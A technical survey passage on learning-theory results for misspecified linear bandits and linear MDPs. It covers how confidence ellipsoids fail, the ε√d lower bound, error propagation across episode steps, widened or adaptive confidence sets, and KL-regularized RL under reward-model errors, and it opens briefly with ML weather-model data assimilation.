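A filter can fit its measurements well while its estimates of unmeasured quantities go wrong. In *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models*, Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues (2024) ran 80-member ensembles with several machine-learning weather models, using only real measurements of surface pressure. The filter had to infer winds, temperatures and conditions higher up from the correlations in the ensemble. Four of the five models became unstable within four weeks. One of them, GraphCast, ran stably after the researchers removed small-scale noise from the filter's corrections, and it then fitted the pressure measurements about as well as a physics-based model did. But its errors several kilometres up were nearly three times as large as the physics-based model's and were still growing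 after 60 days. The correlations had become too weak for the filter to infer the state of the rest of the atmosphere from surface pressure.

Later results are better, though the overconfidence remains. In *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues (2026) used GraphCast to evolve only the differences between 20 ensemble members, and a physics-based model to produce the central estimate. Over a month of real observations, including satellite data, this did at least as well as an all-physics system except near the top of the model. In both systems, the ensemble's spread was smaller than its error, even after tuned inflation. They attribute this to a known bias in the filter's update and to model error that neither system accounts for, and note that such overconfidence is common in ensemble forecasting.

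### Measuring how much a system changes

Learning theorists need a way to express how much a system changes, because no agent can keep up with arbitrary changes. Let $\theta_t$ be the true parameter at step t and $\mu_t(a)$ the mean reward of action a. The number of change points L, the total variation V and the path length C over T steps are

$$L = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{\theta_t \neq \theta_{t-1}\}, \qquad V = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_a |\mu_t(a) - \mu_{t-1}(a)|, \qquad C = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \|\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}\|$$

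A variation budget is an upper limit on V. Cheung and colleagues, who credit the idea to Besbes and coauthors (2014), use two budgets for Markov decision processes, one for rewards and one for transition probabilities. At each step, they count the largest change over all states and actions.

The jump from 1 to 2 has one change point and a path length of 1. A drift from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.0001 has the same path length but 10,000 change points. A guarantee that depends on the number of change points, L, is therefore useful for a system that jumps occasionally but nearly worthless for one that drifts. Path length adds up distance travelled and ignores direction, so a gain that flips ten times between 1 and 1.1 also has a path length of 1, even though it stays within 0.1 of its starting value.

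If the parameter moves in a direction that no available action reveals, C grows but V does not. *Non-stationary Bandits with Knapsacks* (2022) treats many such measures as a sum of distances between successive reward distributions, with a different distance for each measure. If every jump has a limited size, a limit on the number of jumps also limits V and C. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) uses this to bound its variation measures by the number of jumps times the length of an episode. A limit on V and C does not limit the number of jumps, as the drift example shows.

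The timing of the changes also matters. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) notes that a change at the boundary between two intervals does not count toward the variation within either. Cutting at step 1,000 therefore splits the jump example into two intervals with no variation. If the drift example is split into 10 equal intervals, each still has a variation of about 0.1, so an agent that starts afresh at each boundary still falls behind within every interval.

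Some papers measure changes in the best policy instead of changes in the system. If all rewards fall by the same amount, V grows but the best action stays the same. But if two actions have rewards of 0.500 and 0.501, a change of 0.002 can reverse which one is better. *Tracking Drift* (2026) bounds how far the best policy moves for agents that always choose with some randomness, set by a temperature μ. The policy moves by at most 1/(μ(1 − γ)) times the change in the system, where γ is the discount factor. With μ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that factor is 100, so a change of 0.001 in the rewards could shift the action probabilities by up to 0.1 in total.

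A budget fixed in advance can greatly overstate how much change the agent faces. *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025) therefore counts only changes in the reward of the option the agent has just played, and proves regret bounds based on the actual totals of these changes.

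## Why confidence ellipsoids fail in misspecified linear bandits and linear MDPs

In a linear bandit, the agent knows a vector x of d features for each option, or arm, and learns only the d weights in θ. If an advertiser describes thousands of advertisements by 50 features each, the agent can learn 50 weights and then estimate the reward of advertisements it has never shown. This greatly reduces exploration, but if the model is wrong, the agent may rule out the best advertisement without trying it.

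Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues named their algorithm OFUL, for "optimism in the face of uncertainty" in linear bandits. Many papers call it LinUCB. In every round, the agent updates its confidence ellipsoid $C_t$ and plays the arm with the highest reward under any θ in it:

$$X_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \max_{\theta \in C_t} x^\top \theta = \arg\max_x \left( x^\top \hat\theta_t + \beta_t \|x\|_{V_t^{-1}} \right)$$

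Here $\beta_t$ is the ellipsoid's radius, given by the right-hand side of the formula in the first section. The factor $\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1} x}$ is small for arms similar to ones the agent has played often.

### Where the proof needs linearity

Let x* be the best arm and θ̃ the parameter in the ellipsoid that made the agent choose $X_{t+1}$. If the ellipsoid contains the true θ, the earlier argument for separate intervals carries over, and the regret of the round is

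$$x^{*\top}\theta - X_{t+1}^\top\theta \;\le\; X_{t+1}^\top(\tilde\theta - \theta) \;\le\; 2\beta_t\|X_{t+1}\|_{V_t^{-1}}$$

The squares of the last factor add up to at most about 2d log T over T rounds, so total regret grows as d√T up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of arms.

Coverage depends on each reward being $X_s^\top\theta$ plus noise $\eta_s$. Now let θ be the best linear approximation, and let $\Delta_s$ be its error for the arm played in round s. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, write out what this does to the estimate:

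$$\hat\theta_t - \theta = -\kappa V_t^{-1}\theta + V_t^{-1}\sum_{s\le t}\eta_s X_s + V_t^{-1}\sum_{s\le t}\Delta_s X_s$$

The radius allows for the first two terms but not the third. Noise partly cancels, so the second term, measured in the ellipsoid's norm, grows only as √(d log t). Misspecification errors repeat whenever the agent plays the same arm, so the third term can grow as ε√t, where the misspecification level ε is the largest error of the best linear approximation. For any positive ε, the third term can eventually exceed the radius. Suppose the θ that best fits all of the actuator's commands is off by 0.01 at u = 1, and the agent always sends u = 1. With the constants used earlier, this θ leaves the confidence sequence after about 4,000 readings.

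### Two arms and a negative θ

*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves that OFUL can fail with only two arms and one feature. Suppose the feature is 1 for arm 1 and 2 for arm 2, so the model predicts rewards of θ and 2θ. The true mean rewards are −0.5 and −0.2, and no θ fits both. Arm 2 is better, but every negative θ ranks arm 1 first.

The agent starts with a wide interval for θ around zero. As long as the interval's upper end is positive, arm 2 has the higher plausible reward, so the agent plays it and sees rewards around −0.2. The estimate settles near −0.1. With a noise level of 0.1 and the same constants as before, the whole interval is below zero after about nine rounds. Every θ in the interval then predicts a higher reward for arm 1, so the agent switches to it, sees rewards around −0.5, and becomes even more certain that θ is negative.

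After 1,000 rounds on arm 1, the estimate is −0.49 ± 0.02. The model predicts about −0.97 for arm 2, and even its most optimistic prediction is −0.93, so the agent never plays arm 2 again and loses 0.3 every round. The nine early rewards from arm 2 were each about eight standard deviations above the model's current prediction, but the rewards from arm 1 outweigh them in the estimate.

The misspecification level does not determine whether this happens. The best compromise here, θ = −0.23, mispredicts each arm's mean reward by 0.27. If the mean rewards were 0.1 and 1.0, the best compromise would have the same error, yet the agent would play the better arm from the first round. Any mix of the two arms would give an estimate between 0.1 and 0.5, and arm 2 ranks first under any positive θ.

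Real data can be far from linear too. Ghosh and colleagues grouped user ratings from a Yahoo search-ranking dataset into 500 clusters and treated each cluster as an arm with 50 features. The average rating was 1.13, and a linear model missed the arms' mean ratings by 0.15 on average and by up to 0.67. OFUL had higher regret on these arms than UCB, an optimistic algorithm that ignores features and keeps a separate interval for each arm.

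### Why other efficient algorithms fail too

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that any algorithm whose regret is about d√T on all linear problems has regret proportional to T on some problem where a single arm departs from the linear model. This includes any such algorithm that might handle the two arms better.

The proof starts from a linear problem with many arms. Suppose there are 5,001 arms and a million rounds. The best arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and each of the other 5,000 does so with probability 0.4. Suppose an efficient algorithm plays the worse arms an average of 5,000 times in total, for a regret of 500. By the pigeonhole principle, at least one worse arm is played at most once on average. By Markov's inequality, a count exceeds three times its average with probability at most 1/3. So with probability at least 1/3, this arm is played at most three times and the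 worse arms together at most 15,000 times.

Raising the neglected arm's probability to 0.6 makes it the best arm. The two problems differ only in this arm, so the algorithm can detect the difference only by playing it. Each play multiplies the probability of a given record by at least 0.4/0.6. By this change of measure, a record with at most three such plays is at least 0.3 times as likely in the new problem as in the old one. With a probability of at least about 0.1, the algorithm still spends 985,000 rounds on the arm that used to be best, losing 0.1 in each, so its expected regret is at least 9,700.

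With 100 times as many rounds and ten times as many arms, the regret would be 5,000 on the linear problem, where it grows as √T, and nearly a million on the altered problem, where it grows as T.

The theorem requires the number of arms to grow as √T, and the altered arm must deviate enough from the linear prediction to become the best. UCB avoids linear regret here because its regret grows as √(NT) with N arms, or as T^(3/4) when N grows as √T, but its regret grows at the same rate on perfectly linear problems. An algorithm that does much better than UCB on linear problems has to leave most arms almost untested, so it cannot detect when one of them is unusually good.

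### Good decisions can spoil the data

In the two-arm example, no θ that fits the data reasonably well ranks the arms correctly. An agent can also go wrong even when the best linear approximation gives a perfect policy. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) shows this in a contextual bandit, where the agent sees some information, called the context, before it acts.

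In their simulation, the context is a number x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Action 1 has a mean reward of 0 when x is below 0.5 and 1 when it is above. Action 2 always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent fits a straight line to each action's rewards. With data from randomly chosen actions, the two lines cross at x = 0.5, and the action with the higher predicted reward is the right one everywhere.

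LinUCB came close to these lines within a few hundred rounds, and its regret fell. After that, it correctly played action 1 almost only when x was above 0.5, where its reward is always about 1, so it collected little of the data at lower x that had kept the line for action 1 in the right place. The line flattened towards 1, which made the action look attractive at lower values of x, and regret per round rose again.

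A second construction makes the nonlinear part very small. The reward of action 1 is 1 in the top fraction s of contexts, where s is at most 0.05, and 0.1 in the rest. The reward of action 2 falls linearly from 1 as the context x rises. Krishnamurthy and colleagues choose the slope so that the best linear approximation again gives the optimal policy, which plays action 2 except in the top fraction. Data from that policy include action 1 only where its reward is 1, so as they accumulate, LinUCB's intervals tighten around a line that predicts 1 for action 1 everywhere. An agent that acted on this line would always play action 1 and lose at least 0.4275 per round.

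The best linear approximation has a mean squared error of at most s/2, which can be arbitrarily small, but its largest error is at least 0.45 because any line misses a jump of 0.9 by at least that much somewhere. The data come from the optimal policy, not from a run of LinUCB. An agent that started playing action 1 everywhere would soon observe rewards of 0.1 and correct its line. The construction therefore proves that the intervals can be badly wrong, but not that LinUCB would lose 0.4275 per round forever. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that the same data mislead Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method that draws a model from the posterior and acts on it.

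Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, give an example in which even the largest misspecification error is tiny. The true θ is (½, −½) and there is no noise. For the first half of the run, only one arm is available in each round, with features (ε, 0) in odd rounds and (0, ε) in even rounds. The linear rewards would be ε/2 and −ε/2, but misspecification errors of −ε and +ε reverse their signs. Least squares therefore converges to (−½, ½), which has both signs wrong.

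In the second half, the agent chooses between an arm with features (2, 1), which gives a reward of ½, and one with features (0, 0), which gives no reward. It predicts −½ for the first, so it chooses the second. Over n rounds it loses about n/4 in reward, although the linear model was never off by more than ε. The errors were small only because the early features were equally small, and the later arm's features are far larger.

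A smaller ε only delays the failure. With ε = 0.01 and the standard radius, the first half must last about 35 million rounds for the agent to become confident enough to reject the better arm, and that number grows roughly as 1/ε². A radius that allows for ε would prevent the failure, but the agent would have to know ε.

### The ε√d barrier

Even a small misspecification level makes the best algorithm lose some reward, and the loss depends on the number of features. Suppose every arm's reward is within ε of a linear function of d features. Lattimore and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent cannot find an arm within about ε of the best by testing a few dozen arms per feature. Their proof builds on an argument from Du, Kakade and colleagues in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019).

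A high-dimensional space can hold a huge number of unit-length feature vectors that are nearly orthogonal, with all pairwise inner products at most ε in absolute value. Suppose each arm has one of these vectors, and one arm pays 1 while the others pay 0. If θ equals the winning arm's feature vector, the linear model predicts exactly 1 for that arm and at most ε in absolute value for the rest, so it is accurate to within ε whichever arm wins. But testing a losing arm returns 0 and gives no information about which of the other arms wins, so with k arms the agent needs (k + 1)/2 tests on average to find the winner.

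More generally, for some sets of features, an agent that must find an arm within mε of the best needs at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(\frac{d-1}{8m^2}\right)$$

tests on average, even without noise. With 800 features and m = 2, that is about 35 billion. If the agent accepts a loss of slightly more than 2ε(1 + √(2d)), or 82ε in this case, then 4d log log d + 16 tests are always enough, which is about 6,100. The number of tests falls from exponential in d to almost proportional to d once the agent accepts a loss of order ε√d.

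The factor √d comes from extrapolation. Least squares predicts an untested arm's reward as a weighted sum of the measured rewards, with positive and negative weights. Errors of size ε whose signs match those of the weights all push the prediction in the same direction. The absolute weights can add up to √(2d) even when the agent has chosen the tested arms almost as well as possible.

For a bandit with n rounds and k arms, Lattimore and colleagues give an algorithm that eliminates arms in phases and has regret of order

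$$\sqrt{dn\log(nk)} + \varepsilon n\sqrt{d}\,\log n$$

The second term grows in proportion to n. They also prove that some problems force an average loss of at least ε√((d − 1)/(8 log k)) per round until the number of rounds reaches about half the number of arms. With ε = 0.01, 801 features and 22,000 arms, that is about 0.03 per round for the first 11,000 rounds.

An agent with few arms can avoid the barrier by testing all of them. Some features also make extrapolation safe. For example, if every arm's feature vector is a weighted average of the tested arms' vectors, the predictions can be off by at most 3ε. But random features often give the hard case when there are many arms and dimensions.

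The barrier disappears in supervised learning because the usual measure is the average squared error on inputs like those in the training data. After n observations, that error is of order d/n + ε², with no factor of d on the ε² term. A bandit agent instead looks for the arm with the highest predicted reward, and the model may well greatly overestimate that arm's reward.

### When LinUCB still works

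The barrier concerns the worst pattern of errors of size ε. Liu and colleagues study an easier pattern, in which the model's error for each arm is at most a fraction ρ of the gap between that arm's reward and the best arm's. The model must be exact for the best arm but can be far off for bad ones. The bias in the estimate then depends on the agent's regret, so it grows slowly once the agent plays mostly good arms. If ρ is small enough, ordinary LinUCB has regret of order √T/(1 − ρ), with no term proportional to T.

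The condition on ρ is strict, with a limit of roughly 0.024/d after a trillion rounds. Liu and colleagues suggest that LinUCB tolerates a constant level of misspecification in most practical cases because 1/√(log T) is still 0.19 at that point, but their condition also divides this by 8d. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With θ = 0.5, the arms with rewards 0.1 and 1.0 have ρ = 0.44, far above the limit, yet LinUCB never chooses the wrong one.

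*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) describes such cases more directly, proving that LinUCB keeps its usual d√T regret when the true rewards lie inside a "robust region". Roughly, this is the region where the fitted model ranks the best arm first whatever mix of arms the agent has played. For example, rewards of 0.1 and 1.0 are in the region, but rewards of −0.5 and −0.2 are not. An agent cannot easily check this in advance, because it would need to know the true rewards.

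### Errors that travel backward through an episode

In a Markov decision process, the agent's actions also affect which states it reaches. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study linear MDPs, in which each episode has H steps and every pair of state s and action a has a known feature vector φ(s, a). Rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in these features:

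$$r_h(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h, \qquad P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s')$$

The vectors $\theta_h$ and $\mu_h(s')$ are unknown. If both equations hold, the expected total reward from step h onwards, written Q_h(s, a), is also linear in φ for every policy. The agent can therefore estimate Q_h by least squares without listing all the states.

Their algorithm works backward from the last step. At step h, it takes each past episode k and adds the reward the agent received to the best value it currently estimates for the next state. It then fits a weight vector $w_h$ to these targets:

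$$w_h = \arg\min_w \sum_k \left[ r_h^k + \max_a \hat Q_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^k, a) - w^\top\phi(s_h^k, a_h^k) \right]^2 + \kappa\|w\|^2$$

The agent forms an optimistic estimate of Q_h by adding a bonus $\beta\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$ to the fitted value and capping the result at H. The matrix $\Lambda_h$ plays the same role as V in the linear bandit, so the bonus in a direction shrinks as the agent gathers data along it, however badly the model fits in that direction.

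The regression target for step h includes the estimate for step h + 1, so errors at later steps carry over to earlier ones. Suppose each regression adds 0.1 to the error already in its target. The estimate for the last step is then 0.1 too high, the one before it is 0.2 too high, and after ten regressions the error is 1. The maximum over actions can make this worse, because it tends to select the action whose value the agent overestimates most.

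Extrapolation can also multiply the errors. A bound that Lattimore and colleagues prove for a single regression on well-chosen state-action pairs limits its error to ε + (ε + e)√(2d) when the targets are off by up to e. With eight features, √(2d) is 4, and applying the bound repeatedly gives 5ε for the last step, 25ε for the one before and 105ε for the one before that. After ten steps it is about 1.7 million times ε. This is a worst-case bound, and actual errors may be much smaller.

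A linear MDP prevents this multiplication. Its transition probabilities are linear in φ, so the expected value of the next state is linear in φ for any value estimate the agent uses. An error in the later estimate therefore adds no misspecification to the earlier regression. Averaging over next states also cannot increase the largest error, so errors add across steps instead of multiplying.

This still leaves a cost when the MDP is only approximately linear. If the model is within ε of the truth in total variation distance, which compares whole distributions over next states, Jin and colleagues show that regret over T steps is of order

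$$\sqrt{d^3H^3T} + \varepsilon dHT$$

ignoring logarithms. The second term amounts to εdH² per episode. One factor of H arises because a wrong transition can change the value of the next state by up to H, and the other because the errors accumulate over H steps. With ten features, 20 steps and ε = 0.001, the term is 4 per episode, out of a maximum reward of 20, before any constant factors.

The model's accuracy on whole distributions matters. Du and colleagues consider models in which each transition probability is within ε of the truth, but over a million possible next states, these small errors can add up to a completely wrong distribution. Their example is a binary tree in which the agent goes left or right at each level and only one state at the bottom gives a reward. A tree with 20 levels has 524,288 bottom states. Nearly perpendicular features again make the linear model accurate everywhere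 without revealing where the reward is.

The number of episodes needed to find a good policy in such trees grows exponentially with H if ε is at least of order √(H/d). This holds even if the agent knows every transition but not the reward, so better exploration of the dynamics would not help. By contrast, Du and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Wen and Van Roy that a polynomial number of samples is enough in deterministic systems if the optimal values are exactly linear.

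The exponential bound is consistent with the ε√d barrier. When ε is √(H/d), ε√d equals √H, which is larger than the tree's maximum reward of 1, so a guarantee of that order promises nothing. With smaller errors, an agent can learn efficiently if it has a simulator that can start from any state. Lattimore and colleagues have such an agent estimate each policy's values from fresh simulated runs instead of from its own estimates for the next step, which avoids multiplying errors. If the linear model is within ε for every policy's values, the final policy's loss is at most of order

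$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{d}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where γ is the discount factor. They believe that the factor 1/(1 − γ)² cannot be improved. With 100 features and γ = 0.99, the bound is 100,000ε, so an error of 0.00001 in the values could cost about 1, on a scale where the total discounted reward is at most 100.

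## Widening confidence sets to allow for misspecification

An agent that knows the misspecification level ε can make its confidence set wide enough to cover the model's errors as well as the noise. In the earlier actuator example, the θ that best fits all commands is off by 0.01 at u = 1, the only command the agent sends. This error shifts the estimate by 0.01 however many readings the agent collects, so the agent adds 0.01 to the half-width of its interval. After t readings, the half-width is the radius of the confidence ellipsoid divided by about √t, so this is the same as adding ε√t to the radius.

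With the constants used earlier, the half-width is then 0.069 instead of 0.059 after 100 readings, 0.016 instead of 0.006 after 10,000, and 0.011 instead of 0.0007 after a million. The half-width never falls below 0.01, so θ stays inside the set. If the agent assumes an error of only 0.005, the set still ends up excluding θ, but after about 17,000 readings instead of about 4,000.

### A known level in a linear MDP

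Jin and colleagues widen the bonus in their algorithm for linear MDPs, LSVI-UCB, in the same way. In episode k, the bonus for a state and action with features φ is $\beta_k\|\phi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$, with

$$\beta_k = c\left(d\sqrt{\iota} + \varepsilon\sqrt{kd}\right)H, \qquad \iota = \log\frac{2dT}{\delta}$$

Here d is the number of features, H the number of steps in an episode, T the total number of steps over all episodes, δ the allowed probability of failure, and c a constant that is the same for every problem. The first term covers noise and the second covers misspecification. If the transition probabilities are off by ε, the expected value of the next state can be off by about εH. In the worst case, the errors from all k episodes push the estimate in the same direction.

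The quantity $1/\|\phi\|^2_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$ acts as the number of observations the agent has in the direction φ. With m such observations, the bonus is

$$cH\left(d\sqrt{\frac{\iota}{m}} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{dk}{m}}\right)$$

The first part shrinks as m grows, but the second never falls below cεH√d, because m can be at most k for a feature vector of length 1. If the agent neglects a direction, m stays the same while k rises, so the bonus grows until the agent tries that direction again. With an ordinary ellipsoid, the bonus for a neglected direction does not grow in this way.

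With probability at least 1 − δ, this bonus achieves the regret bound given earlier, which with logarithms included is $\sqrt{d^3H^3T\iota^2} + \varepsilon dHT\sqrt{\iota}$, up to a constant factor. The second term is proportional to T because the bonus stops shrinking. The data from k episodes are spread over d directions, so a typical direction has about k/d observations, and the second part of its bonus is about cεdH. The agent can keep losing that much per step without detecting the loss. But this loss is proportional to ε, so it is small when the model is nearly correct. By contrast, in the example by Lattimore and colleagues where misspecification reversed the signs of the rewards, an agent with an ordinary ellipsoid lost ½ per round in the second half of the run, however small ε was.

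Widening also enlarges the confidence set only slightly at first. The two terms in β_k become equal after about dι/ε² episodes. With ten features, 20 steps per episode and δ = 0.05, that is about 19,000 episodes for ε = 0.1 and nearly 300 million for ε = 0.001.

Even the wider bonus does not make the estimates fully optimistic, because the best linear function misses the true values at every step. Jin and colleagues prove only that the estimate at the first step is at most 4H²ε below the optimal value. With H = 20 steps and ε = 0.001, this bound is 1.6, out of a maximum total reward of 20.

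In linear bandits, the slope of the regret in T can be smaller. Lattimore and colleagues showed that LinUCB with a suitably widened radius has regret of order d√T + ε√d·T, up to logarithmic factors. The coefficient of T matches the ε√d barrier.

### When the agent does not know ε

The agent cannot simply estimate ε from its data, because ε is the largest error over all arms, including those it has hardly tried. In *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021) instead run several learners, each assuming a different value of ε, and let a master algorithm choose among them.

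Each learner predicts rewards by regression and then picks an action at random, favouring those with high predictions. In the simplest version, with K actions, an action whose predicted reward is g below the best gets probability 1/(K + γg), and the best action gets the rest. The learner keeps γ at or below √K/ε, where ε is the size of the errors it assumes, so it tries actions that look bad more often when it assumes larger errors. With two actions, a predicted gap of 0.3 and γ at this limit, it tries the worse-looking action about 2% of the time if ε = 0.01 and 16% of the time if ε = 0.1.

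With d features, exploration costs about dT/γ in regret, and the model's errors cost about γε²T. Setting γ = √d/ε makes both equal to ε√d T. A learner that assumes the wrong level ε′ pays about

$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon'}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon'}\right)\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T$$

A rough guess is therefore good enough. Foster and colleagues use the levels e⁻¹, e⁻², e⁻³ and so on down to about 1/T, which takes 13 learners for a million rounds. Unless ε is negligible, one of these levels is within a factor of e of it, and the bracket is then at most 3.1 instead of 2.

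The master is a bandit algorithm whose arms are the learners. In each round it picks one learner at random and plays that learner's action, and only that learner receives the result. A good learner that the master rarely picks learns slowly and may look worse than it is. To correct for this, each learner gives an observation more weight if the master was unlikely to pick that learner. The master's regret bound also contains a negative term that offsets the extra regret. This extra regret does not depend on ε, so Foster and colleagues can tune the master without knowing ε.

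The total regret is of order d√T log T + ε√d T, almost the same as when ε is known. This result settled a question that Lattimore and colleagues had left open. The ε in this bound is the root mean square, over rounds, of the largest error among the available actions, so it can be much smaller than the largest error in any round. If the model is off by 0.3 in 1% of rounds and exact in the rest, this ε is 0.03.

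### Low regret and a correct list are different goals

A later result seems to contradict this one. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits*, study an agent that screens arms, such as drug candidates. Using as few tests as possible, the agent must list every arm whose mean reward is within ε of the best, where ε is a tolerance and not the misspecification level. The whole list must be correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

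Li and colleagues argue that an agent that knows the linear model is wrong but has no bound on the errors is no better off than one without features. They support this with a proposition that the minimum number of tests is the same as without features once the allowed error passes a certain value. That value is never more than the difference between the best and worst arms' rewards. When errors can be that large, testing some arms cannot settle whether another belongs on the list.

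Both results can hold because the agents have different guarantees. The agent of Foster and colleagues is guaranteed a low total loss, and this guarantee weakens as ε grows. The agent never has to stop, bound ε or guarantee anything about a particular arm. The agent of Li and colleagues has to give a completely correct list with the same probability whatever ε is.

Suppose the best arm has a mean reward of 0.5, the tolerance is 0.1, and the model predicts 0.35 for an arm the agent has never tested. If errors can reach 0.1, the arm's mean reward might be 0.45, which would put it on the list, so the agent has to test it. An agent that only wants low regret can ignore this arm, because 0.45 is less than the reward it already gets. If errors can reach 0.2, the arm's mean reward might be 0.55, and ignoring it would then add 0.05 to the regret each round. The regret bound grows with ε, so it allows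 for this loss, but a list that omitted the arm would be wrong.

For the same reason, the master algorithm cannot replace a confidence set. An agent with a safety limit needs a set that contains the truth, and the master algorithm only finds a learner that earns good rewards.

If the agent has a bound on ε, Li and colleagues propose adding ε√d to the radius of each prediction. Their basic guarantee for small errors requires every arm to be more than 2ε√d away from the cutoff for the list. With 16 features and ε = 0.01, that distance is 0.08, so if the closest arm is 0.1 from the cutoff, the usable margin is only 0.02. The bound on the number of tests grows roughly as the inverse square of the usable margin, so it is about 25 times as large as for an exactly linear problem.

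### Testing the model and switching

An agent can also test whether the linear model fits and drop it if it doesn't. Ghosh and colleagues do this in an algorithm called Robust Linear Bandit, or RLB:

1. Choose d + 1 arms and sample each of them k times.
2. Build a confidence ellipsoid for θ from the first d arms.
3. Use the ellipsoid to predict an interval for the reward of the last arm.
4. Compute a second interval for that arm from its own k samples.
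5. If the two intervals overlap, play OFUL for the remaining rounds. Otherwise, ignore the features and play UCB.

The test works well on the earlier two-arm example, where the features are 1 and 2 and the mean rewards are −0.5 and −0.2. With 50 samples of each arm, a noise level of 0.1 and the same constants as before, extrapolating from the first arm gives about −1.0 ± 0.16 for the second, while the second arm's own samples give about −0.2 ± 0.03. The intervals are far apart, so RLB switches to UCB, which finds the better arm.

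Ghosh and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithms, RLB has regret of order d√T if the model is exactly linear, and √(NT) with N arms if the deviations from linearity are large and spread over most arms. The precise condition for the second bound is that predicting an arm from any d others with independent features gives an error of at least some fixed amount with high probability.

Ghosh and colleagues tried RLB on synthetic problems with 1,000 arms and 20 features. RLB's initial test sampled 21 arms 50 times each, which took 1,050 rounds. When the rewards were linear, RLB chose OFUL, and its regret then closely followed OFUL's. When they were not, it chose UCB and avoided OFUL's high regret. The reported error probability is 0.0001 in both cases, which presumably comes from a formula, since 1,000 runs are too few to measure it. The nonlinear case was also easy because every arm deviated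 from the linear model by more than 2, which is 20 times the noise level. The result is therefore little evidence of how RLB would handle deviations of, say, 0.1.

The Yahoo ratings described earlier were a harder test. With 70 samples per tested arm, RLB correctly switched to UCB, but only after 3,570 rounds of testing, during which its regret was high. With 10 samples per arm, the intervals were wide enough to overlap, so RLB kept the linear model and had the same high regret as OFUL. Intervals can overlap because the model fits or because the agent has too little data to detect that it doesn't, and RLB keeps the linear model in both cases.

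RLB is also likely to miss a single deviant arm. In the synthetic setting it tests 21 of 1,000 arms, so if only one arm breaks the linear pattern, the test has a 2.1% chance of including it. If the test misses that arm, all the tested arms fit, RLB plays OFUL, and it never repeats the test. If the deviant arm is the best one, RLB may lose a fixed amount in every later round. Testing every arm would solve this but give up the benefit of features.

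### When the errors do not change the decision

Misspecification causes regret only if it leads the agent to choose a worse arm. With 800 features and ε = 0.001, Lattimore and colleagues' guarantee implies that an agent can find an arm within about 0.082 of the best. If every other arm is at least 0.1 worse than the best one, the arm it finds must be the best, and its regret stops growing. The agent must repeat its tests because of noise, but for a fixed probability of failure the number of repeats does not depend on T, so neither does the total regret. If the probability of failure must fall as 1/T, the regret grows as log T.

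Errors can be much larger than this if they are confined to bad arms. One such case is gap-adjusted misspecification, described earlier, where each arm's error is at most a fraction ρ of its gap to the best arm. LinUCB's guarantee requires a smaller ρ the longer the agent runs. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proves that an algorithm that eliminates arms in phases can handle any ρ up to 1/(16√d), where d is the number of features, however long it runs. With 100 features and a trillion rounds, the limits on ρ are 0.00024 for LinUCB and 0.006 for the new algorithm.

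In each phase, the algorithm estimates θ using only data from that phase. If all the remaining arms are within g of the best, the model's errors for them are at most ρg. These errors shift any prediction by at most √(2d)ρg, which is less than 0.09g when ρ is within the limit. As the agent eliminates bad arms, g falls and so do the errors. LinUCB keeps using its early data from bad arms, for which the model's errors are larger.

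Liu and colleagues multiply the original algorithm's threshold for eliminating an arm by eight. Unlike the radius for a known ε, this threshold still shrinks to zero. Regret is of order √(dT log(kT)) with k arms, and it grows only as log T if the best arm is ahead of all others by a fixed gap.

As with the robust region, the agent cannot check this condition in advance. The two arms with rewards of −0.5 and −0.2 are far outside the limit. A model that fits the better arm exactly has θ = −0.1, so it misses the other arm's reward by 0.4, which is 1.33 times the 0.3 gap between the two rewards.

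### Learning with a penalty for leaving a reference policy

When developers train language models on human feedback, they usually penalise the model for moving too far from a reference policy, typically the model before this training. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study how errors in the reward model affect an agent with such a penalty. For a context x, the agent maximises its expected reward minus 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its policy π from the reference policy. The best policy for a reward function R is

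$$\pi(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)\,e^{\eta R(x,a)}$$

A larger η means a weaker penalty. The agent fits R by least squares, adds a bonus for uncertainty plus the known misspecification level ε, and samples its action from the policy above. With probability at least 1 − δ, the stated regret bound is of order

$$\eta\left[D\log\frac{NT}{\delta} + \varepsilon^2 T\right]$$

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and D measures how often a new observation can still separate candidates that agreed on the earlier data. Regret here means the shortfall from the best policy under the penalty, which may itself earn less reward than the best policy without one.

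The misspecification term contains ε² instead of ε because the policy changes smoothly with the predicted rewards. Suppose two actions have equal rewards, the reference policy picks each half the time, η is 10, and the model overestimates one reward by 0.01. The agent then picks that action 52.5% of the time and loses about 0.0001. An agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted reward could lose up to 0.01 from the same error if the overestimated action were slightly worse. This advantage shrinks as the penalty weakens, and ηε² exceeds ε when η exceeds 1/ε.

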